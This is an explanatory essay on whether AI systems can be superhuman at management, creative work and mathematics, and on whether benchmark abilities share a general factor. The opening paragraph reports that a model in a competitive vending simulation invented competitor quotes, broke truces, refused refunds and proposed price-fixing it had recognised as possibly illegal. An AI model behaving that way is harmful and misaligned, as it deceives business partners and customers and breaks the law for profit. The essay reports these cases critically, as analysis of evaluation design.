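A score that counts only money also rewards bad behaviour. In a competitive version of the test, several agents run rival machines. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up quotes from competitors when bargaining with suppliers, and that it broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It once recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

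The simulation stops after a year, so a bad reputation can't hurt a model afterwards, just as in a one-off negotiation. A real shop that refused nearly every refund would lose customers and might end up in court, so the leaderboard could overrate ruthless models as managers.

### Tungsten cubes and empty shelves

AIs have had more trouble running real businesses. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Claudius lost money, had an identity crisis and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

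The second phase went much better. Claudius got newer models and software for keeping track of customers, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though it still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. Because the models and tools changed together, it is hard to tell which caused the improvement.

A sister machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Office workers who enjoy tricking a chatbot are unusual customers, but any real business will have a few people who try to cheat it.

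In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put a Claude agent called Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article in the German retail press, reports that after about five months the shop had taken in around $20,000 and just over $60,000 was left. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

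Revenue of about $4,000 a month doesn't cover the $7,500 rent. The true loss is probably larger than the fall in the budget, because the company must be paying some of the bills separately. Five months' rent and the roughly $20,000 that Andon Labs owed Anthropic for using Claude come to about $57,500, which accounts for almost all of the fall and leaves almost nothing for stock and wages. New shops often lose money at first, and a human manager might have struggled with the same site. Without a comparable shop run by a person, nobody can tell how much of the loss is due to Luna.

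Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. Two weeks after the opening, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described business as booming. Months later the café still wasn't profitable, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Mona had noticed that staff were throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Groups of office workers came in at lunchtime, found nothing else to eat and left.

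This is an elementary mistake, and the standard solution is well known. If a pastry costs c and sells for p, and leftovers are worthless, the café should order the quantity q for which

probability that demand is no more than q = (p − c) / p

A pastry that costs 10 kronor and sells for 40 has a margin of 30, or 0.75 of its price. The café should therefore order enough to serve every customer on three days out of four, and it will usually have some waste on those days. Any frontier model could explain this formula if asked, but Mona focused on reducing waste at the expense of the goal that mattered, and kept to that decision for months while customers walked out.

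### A lenient boss

Luna and Mona also manage people. Luna advertised jobs, held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, and chose staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one of them arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and the lateness went on for months. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its notes for existing policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

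In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded that there was no issue. etailment counted 27 late arrivals for which Luna gave no warning. The staff seem to like Luna, which sends friendly messages and is generous with days off. But Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna overlooked employment law unless workers raised it. Despite Luna's friendliness, an employee less confident about speaking up might have lost out.

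An experiment with a handful of staff is too small to show how AI management affects output, but larger experiments have tested parts of the job. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. An AI voice agent or a human recruiter interviewed each applicant, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI did better than working recruiters at this one task. Applicants it interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job a month later.

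In a field experiment published in 2021 by Siliang Tong, Nan Jia and colleagues, employees performed better with feedback from AI than from human managers, but telling them that it came from AI reduced the benefit. An AI manager might therefore give better feedback than a person, and its staff might still perform worse because they know it comes from an AI. In both experiments people remained in charge of the goals, and neither tested whether an AI could lead a team through a bad year.

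### When four agents are worse than one

If AI is better at managing copies of itself than people, a group of agents should be able to do more than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. They gave teams of up to four agents the same tools and the same total computing budget as a single agent. The table shows how much better or worse the teams did on three of the six benchmarks:

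| Type of team | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: agents work alone and a program joins up their answers | +57% | −70% | −15% |
| Decentralised: every agent can message every other | +75% | −42% | −5% |
| Centralised: a coordinator hands out the work and checks it | +81% | −50% | −3% |
| Hybrid: a coordinator, plus some messages between agents | +73% | −39% | −2% |

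Averaged over all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. Their performance depended mostly on whether the task could be split up. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent can make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up computing that the agents needed for reasoning.

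Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks, but this threshold is only a rough guide. A decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent on a test of office work, where the single agent managed 63%, and a centralised team did 19% worse on a test of computer administration, where the single agent managed only 34%. The formula behind the threshold explains about 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicts the best type of team for 87% of the combinations held back to test it.

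The equal budgets made the comparison fair, but they also removed the main advantage of copying, which is that a firm can pay for more workers. The teams might have done better if each agent had had a full budget. The models are also from 2025. Better models will score above 45% on many of these tasks and need less help, but people will presumably give teams harder tasks, and teams may be useful again on those.

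Larger teams have more coordinating to do. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so four agents have 6 pairs and eight have 28. Fred Brooks, who managed software projects at IBM, used the same arithmetic in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar effect in agents that build web applications. The amount of text each agent had to process was lowest with about eight agents and rose as the team grew further. The study measured the amount of processing, so a bigger team might still produce a better application.

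### Thirty thousand agents

In September 2026, Anthropic described running about 30,000 agents at the same time. That many agents form about 450 million possible pairs, so the group can work only if most pairs never need to communicate. Software and AI research suit this fairly well, because many experiments and small code changes can proceed independently.

In the same month, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development is automated. The company reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's own scale, "led" means that Claude takes the lead on a piece of work and people supervise it. The figure covers research and development, not the running of the company.

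Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a model might overrate work that resembles its own. Outside researchers could test for this by rating a random sample. The increase since February is probably too large for a moderate bias to explain fully, unless the newer models also rate more generously. Even accurate ratings would only measure who led the work, not how good the results were.

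People still limit how fast such an organisation can work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic could let agents review each other's work, but copies of one model may miss the same errors, and people would then be responsible for code that no human had read.

### Goals that last for months

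Hardly any of this evidence concerns the hardest part of management, which is pursuing a goal for months and changing course when necessary. A simulated year of running vending machines takes hours or days of real time, and the goal never changes. *AutoVend* (2026) lists the newer tests of this kind, which cover an online shop, a supermarket or, at most, four online shops that share a warehouse. The real experiments have lasted longer, but each involved a few machines or a single shop, and people at Andon Labs stepped in when something went badly wrong.

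A convincing test would need many businesses. Suppose the annual profits of similar shops have a standard deviation of $50,000, and an AI manager adds $10,000 a year on average. Researchers would need about 200 shops run by AI and 200 run by people for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Andon Labs can't afford that, but a large retail chain could randomly assign AI managers to some of its branches. The chain would have to run the trial for several years to find out whether good staff left or regular customers stopped coming.

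Even then, head office would have set the goal. Chief executives also have to decide when a goal is no longer worth pursuing. Luna was told to open a shop and make a profit. The shop's takings are about half its rent, and a good human manager might have asked by now whether the site should be a shop at all.

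## Could an AI be superhuman at creative work?

Psychologists usually define creativity as producing work that is both new and good. A page of random letters is new but worthless, and a perfect copy of *Hamlet* is excellent but not new. A novelist or mathematician therefore can't do well by copying existing work, the way a shopkeeper can by copying successful shops.

Researchers who compare people and AI at creative work can look at the average piece, the best piece or the variety across many pieces, and the answers can conflict. Suppose an editor asks five people for one poem each about grief, asks an AI for five, and marks them all out of 10 without knowing who wrote which:

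| | Marks | Average | Best | Different central images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 5.2 | 9 | 5 |
| One AI | 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.2 | 8 | 1 (the sea) |

The AI does better on average quality but worse on its best poem and on variety. Somebody who needs a verse for a condolence card tonight should use the AI. An editor with room for one poem should print the one that scored 9, and readers of a whole anthology would soon tire of the AI's poems because they keep returning to the sea.

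An AI can write far more than five poems, which helps it catch up. Suppose marks follow a bell curve, and people's poems average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while the AI's average 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 100 poems is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best human poem would get about 8.8 and the AI's best about 8.3. To match the best human poem, the AI would need to write nearly 3,000. It could do that quickly, though even 3,000 might not be enough if the poems all resembled each other. Somebody would also have to read them to find the good one, as editors do with fiction, because a computer can't do the sorting as it can in mathematics.

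### Ten unrelated words

Many comparisons use tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, people list ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. A program turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near it. As *CreativityPrism* (2025) describes, the score depends on how far apart the vectors point:

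score = average of (1 − cos θ) over all pairs of words

where θ is the angle between two words' vectors. "Cat" and "dog" point in similar directions and add little to the score, while "cat" and "parliament" add more.

Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people. They had GPT-4 choose the most likely next word at every step, which makes a model give nearly the same list of words each time, so the result is based on little more than one good list.

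A much larger study by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, published in January 2026, compared models from 2023 and 2024 with 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth averaged higher still. GPT-4 also repeated itself, using "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in about 1.4% of theirs.

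Models also rarely match the best human answers on other creative tasks. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) tested 14 models, partly by asking for unusual uses of everyday objects. All of them beat the average person, but only 0.28% of their answers were as good as the top tenth of human answers. The study found no clear improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months.

These results are weaker evidence about creativity than they seem. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) ran the word task on a program that picks dictionary words at random and on another that exploits the scoring method. Neither program is creative, yet both scored higher than the language models. The test measures only novelty, which is easy to achieve without quality. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons of people and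 models and finds that they contradict each other, probably because their methods differ so much. So although the evidence that models lag behind the most creative people is consistent with older models being weak, I wouldn't use it to predict how a newer one would do at real creative work.

### What readers prefer

Reader studies test something closer to real creative work. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment in which 1,634 people read poems by ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and GPT-3.5's imitations of them. Readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or the AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A separate group of 696 people rated the AI's poems higher on most qualities, such as rhythm and beauty. Few of these readers knew much about poetry, and the researchers suspect they liked the AI's poems because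 they were easier to understand.

Experienced readers have different tastes from ordinary readers. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had graduates of creative writing programmes and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 28 experts and 131 ordinary readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while ordinary readers were divided.

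The researchers then trained versions of GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors. The experts now preferred the AI's passages, strongly for their likeness to the author's style and moderately for their quality. The training had removed features that made the ordinary models' writing recognizable as AI, such as frequent clichés. Training cost a median of $81 per author.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so its poor results with ordinary prompting probably understate what current models can do. After training, it was superhuman at short imitations when compared with trained writers. But those writers were also imitating the original authors, so nobody has shown that the AI writes better than the authors they imitated. Imitation also tests quality much more than novelty, since a program that writes a good page in Virginia Woolf's style is using a style she had to invent. Short imitations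 also don't test whether an AI can keep a novel coherent for several hundred pages.

### Time is a river

The best-known evidence that AI writing lacks variety is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the 1,250 answers seemed to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Models from different companies often gave similar answers to other open-ended requests, so switching to another model might not add much variety.

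Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and dispute much of it. They sorted the metaphors by what each one compared time to and found more than two groups. They also object that the original study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will always resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, even if their writers are highly original. Some extra similarity remained under a fairer comparison, and different prompts reliably made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether the effect is real.

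Direct comparisons with people are more useful here. GPT-4's heavy use of "microscope" is one example. In another, from 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some using ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories with AI ideas were also more similar to each other.

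Prompting can increase variety, so part of the problem is that people ask models for "a metaphor" and accept the first one. A developer could also reward a model for giving answers that differ from its earlier ones. This is easier than rewarding quality, because a program can measure how similar two texts are but can't reliably determine which is better.

### Sixty-eight open problems

A computer can check a proof, so mathematics offers a much better test of an AI's best work. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In August 2026, 652 were still unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of them into a benchmark. Bloom chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

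A model has to prove or disprove each claim in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, a library of 476,000 papers and no internet access. Nobody had solved any of the problems when the benchmark was set up, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other frontier models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different harnesses:

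| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (solved in the main test) | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (solved in the main test) | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, because 172 attempts at other problems failed. An average attempt achieved nothing, but people remember the best work in mathematics, as they do in art, and Astra solved five problems that no mathematician had solved.

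The test is also harder because it requires proofs in Lean. An earlier OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's claims in 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a result that the paper could cite. Astra may therefore have failed on some problems because it couldn't translate a proof into Lean, rather than because it couldn't find one. Nobody has given mathematicians the same problems and 72 hours to solve them, though their record before August suggests that few would solve even one.

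### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. This was far more mathematics than anyone could quickly check. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had solutions, many of them from this release.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of manuscripts answers one problem, the company published something for about 9% of them. Existing tests had become too easy, including the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

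OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only errors found in the first day.

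According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a result is correct, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. The other 58% depend on ordinary review, and until mathematicians have read them, we have only OpenAI's claim that they are correct. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the company's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group hasn't endorsed them, which is more plausible, since no small group could have checked so many papers in a few weeks.

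The state of checking varies even among OpenAI's most famous results, which include some from September and later in October:

| Result | Checked by computer | Checked by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about which problems are hard even to solve approximately | yes | almost nobody understood the proof a day after its release |
| A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid motion | yes | a Cambridge team found that the Lean proof and the written paper don't match |
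| A proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound | yes | five physicists confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem |
| A disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast any program can solve certain puzzles | yes | OpenAI named three computer scientists to lead a review |

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes seeing the first of these up close, because his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career. She found the manuscript unclear and full of references to earlier work that it didn't explain. The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes papers probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the Cambridge team, thinks the Lean code does solve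 the problem. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes the plans for reviewing the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The physicists who examined the Yang–Mills proof don't claim to understand it fully. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they published about a million lines of Lean code in November, but the 1,147-page written proof was still private. The result covers only half of the official problem. The other half is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles, which the physicist Edward Witten considers much harder.

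### New answers or new ideas?

A correct proof needn't contain a new idea. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI's advantage was mostly persistence in carrying out a known plan, which is closer to superhuman speed and numbers than to superhuman originality. Witten doesn't expect the massless-particle problem to be solved soon, because no similar plan exists for it.

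Importance is also partly a matter of taste. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That is one expert's opinion, but seven interesting results in a day would still be extraordinary for any human research group.

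Finding a good question is creative work too. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of its own problems, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specialised ones. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If they are right, the model did something that the Erdős benchmark can't test, because Bloom chose all of its questions.

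Originality is hard to establish when outsiders can't see what a model learned from. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of having had access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve. He also told *Scientific American* that people should treat OpenAI's claim to have solved problems with a single prompt as unverified until they can try the model themselves.

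Checking mathematical proofs is becoming much easier. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Another company, Axiom Math, translated one of the longest proofs in mathematics and found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers by people. Faster translation would help mathematicians sort true results from false ones, but it wouldn't help them decide which true results deserve their time.

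### Good on paper

Outside mathematics, researchers often judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 49 researchers in language technology to write proposals and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. Without knowing who or what had written each proposal, 79 researchers rated the AI's ideas about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the system generated for one topic were distinct.

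A year later, Si and colleagues tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or an AI one, and each spent over 100 hours on it. Reviewers then judged the finished papers. Scores fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones on every measure. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas moved ahead on several measures.

Any study that relies on first impressions has a serious problem, because a proposal can sound original when nobody has tried it simply because it won't work. The tested system is old, though, and a current model could run a small experiment before proposing anything.

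In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave newer agents the whole job. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, it did about as well.

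Two papers is a very small sample, and the authors may have favoured approaches like their own. Still, the result suggests that building and running the experiments is no longer the main obstacle in this kind of work. Deciding what would count as a convincing answer is harder, and a program can't check that decision the way it can check a proof or test whether code runs faster.

Combining models with different strengths can produce more varied ideas. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for ideas on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Each model kept going until an idea was incoherent or too similar to one it had already given. The best single model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering, produced about 35 ideas per question, compared with about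 18 for the same model without the reasoning.

In the best combination, five models each proposed an idea, another model chose one, and all five saw the choice before trying again. This team produced more ideas than any of its members. It also used far more computing, so part of the gain may come from having five candidates at each step. A team made up of one model from each of five developers did worse than the best single model, so combining models with different blind spots helps only if all of them are good enough.

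The score counts ideas without measuring how good they are. An AI judge rejected an idea for incoherence only if it scored below 15 out of 100, a very low standard. Given how the AI's ideas fared in the experiment by Si and colleagues, the best idea on a longer list isn't necessarily better than the best on a shorter one. To find out, somebody would have to carry out a random sample of the ideas from the teams and the single models.

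### What the grandmasters learned

Chess provides some of the clearest evidence that a machine can have new ideas that experts recognise as good. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas inside it that people didn't already have, and published their method in 2025:

1. Find positions where AlphaZero's choice is much better than an alternative, and look for a pattern in its internal activity that separates the two.
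2. Keep the pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero plays better after learning from examples of it.
3. Discard it if it is as common in human games as in AlphaZero's.
4. Turn the remaining patterns into chess puzzles and give them to grandmasters.

Four of the world's best chess players tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to a second set, then tried a third. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the third set than in the first. Some of the moves went against familiar principles of play, for example by giving up material for an advantage that appeared only much later.

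With only four players and no control group, the study can't rule out that practice alone improved their scores. Evidence from Go makes the result more believable. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals' moves became better and more novel, and the improvement wasn't limited to moves they could have memorised from a program.

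Schut and colleagues discarded any pattern that a weaker program couldn't learn, so their method finds new ideas that people have a fair chance of understanding, but would miss any that only AlphaZero can use. Such an idea would still win games in chess, but there is no comparable test of quality for a poem that no reader could appreciate.

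## Does strength in one ability predict strength in others?

Most of the good evidence about superhuman AI comes from work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Researchers know much less about how well AI would manage people or judge policies. If models that are good at mathematics are reliably good at everything else, a model that proves an old conjecture could probably manage people well too. If they aren't, researchers will have to test models on each kind of work separately.

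Psychologists have debated a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. He proposed that a single general factor explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same analysis to AI models, using benchmarks in place of mental tests.

### One component from many tests

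The standard tool is principal component analysis. It first rescales every test so that the models' scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance of k tests equal to k. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of that total as possible, called the first component. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, this amounts to the model's average score, and its share of the variance is

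(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests were uncorrelated, the first principal component would explain 10% of the variance in their scores. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.68, it would explain (1 + 9 × 0.68)/10, or about 71%.

A single overall score is only a rough guide to how a model will do on any particular test. If a model's maths score has a correlation of 0.68 with its coding score, predicting the coding score from the maths score gives a typical error of √(1 − 0.68²), or 73%, of the error from always guessing the average. Using the average of ten such tests reduces this to 59%. Even an unlimited number of tests couldn't reduce it below √(1 − 0.68), or 57%, because the remaining variation is specific to the coding test.

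### What the scores show

Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a maths test was therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as to its rank on another maths test.

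Some pairs had only about five models in common, so the individual correlations are unreliable, but larger studies show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found that such a factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with a typical 40–60% in people.

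Other studies find more than one dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a first component that accounts for about half the variance in scores and a second that is only just distinguishable from noise. The second component separates models that are good at long computer tasks from models that are good at visual tests and very hard maths. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

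*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight skills, including understanding long documents, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, had very different skill profiles. This doesn't rule out a general factor, because the method assumes that the skills are uncorrelated and so divides anything they have in common among the eight.

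### Would unrelated abilities look related?

Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a high correlation between abilities that have nothing to do with each other. Imagine a sample in which half the models are old and half are new. Within each generation, scores in maths and negotiation are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The new models score 30 points higher on both tests. The gap between generations then adds a variance of 15², or 225, to each test, while differences within a generation add 100. The correlation between maths and negotiation is

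225 / (225 + 100) ≈ 0.69

That is about as high as the correlation Epoch AI found between different kinds of benchmark. But someone choosing between two new models would learn nothing from their maths scores about how well they negotiate.

Epoch AI acknowledges the problem. For example, the models with a measured time horizon range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

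Researchers can remove some of this effect. Krakauer took 19 models with scores on the same five tests and subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) controlled for model size instead, using 4,395 models and 19 tests of reasoning and language. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Most of the correlation remained after each adjustment, but neither removes the whole effect, because models released in the same month can differ hugely in size, and models of the same size can differ in how much training they had.

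Whether to adjust for these effects depends on the question. If developers keep building larger models, and larger models are better at both maths and negotiation, a forecaster should expect both abilities to improve. But the unadjusted correlation is misleading for predicting whether extra training in maths will make a model a better negotiator.

### One ability or many separate efforts?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at unrelated tasks, so whatever raises it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are largely unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

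The Claude models are some evidence that skill in one area doesn't necessarily carry over to others. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skill in one carried over to the rest. Neither point is strong. For example, a developer might buy the data because it improves other skills too.

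Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from any correlation by training copies of one model on different skills and measuring what else improves. In one such case, Hua, Huang and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters to negotiate, and its skill carried over mostly to negotiations with a similar structure. That counts against the deep view, but the evidence comes from only one small model.

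Another approach is to use tests so unusual that developers probably haven't trained models for them. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to study the human mind. Models' scores on these tests correlated with their scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep view predicts. But the tests also revealed weaknesses that a high general score would hide. In one test, the player searches a grid of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures and 0.99 when it also got a description in words, although the words added no new information. Eleven people who were given the same record of earlier moves as the model averaged 0.98.

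The tests in these studies are mostly exams, maths problems, coding and computer tasks. Hardly any involve supervising staff, advising a government or keeping a client's trust for years. A strong correlation between scores on coding and science questions can't show how either relates to an ability the studies didn't measure.

This kind of analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, points out that factor analysis works from differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so this ability couldn't appear as a factor in a comparison between them, however important it is for office work.

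### Is the general factor fading?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He grouped 22 models by release date and analysed four tests within each period: a general knowledge exam, two maths tests and a coding test. Comparing models of similar age removes much of the trend over time. The last column shows what the formula for equally correlated tests would give.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Share by the formula |
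|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 93% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 57% |

The fall to 64% coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised as developers stopped building them in the same way.

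The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this. If four models had completely random scores on four tests, the first component would explain more than half the variance on average, because so few models can differ in only a few ways. Krakauer himself says that four models are too few for a statistical test.

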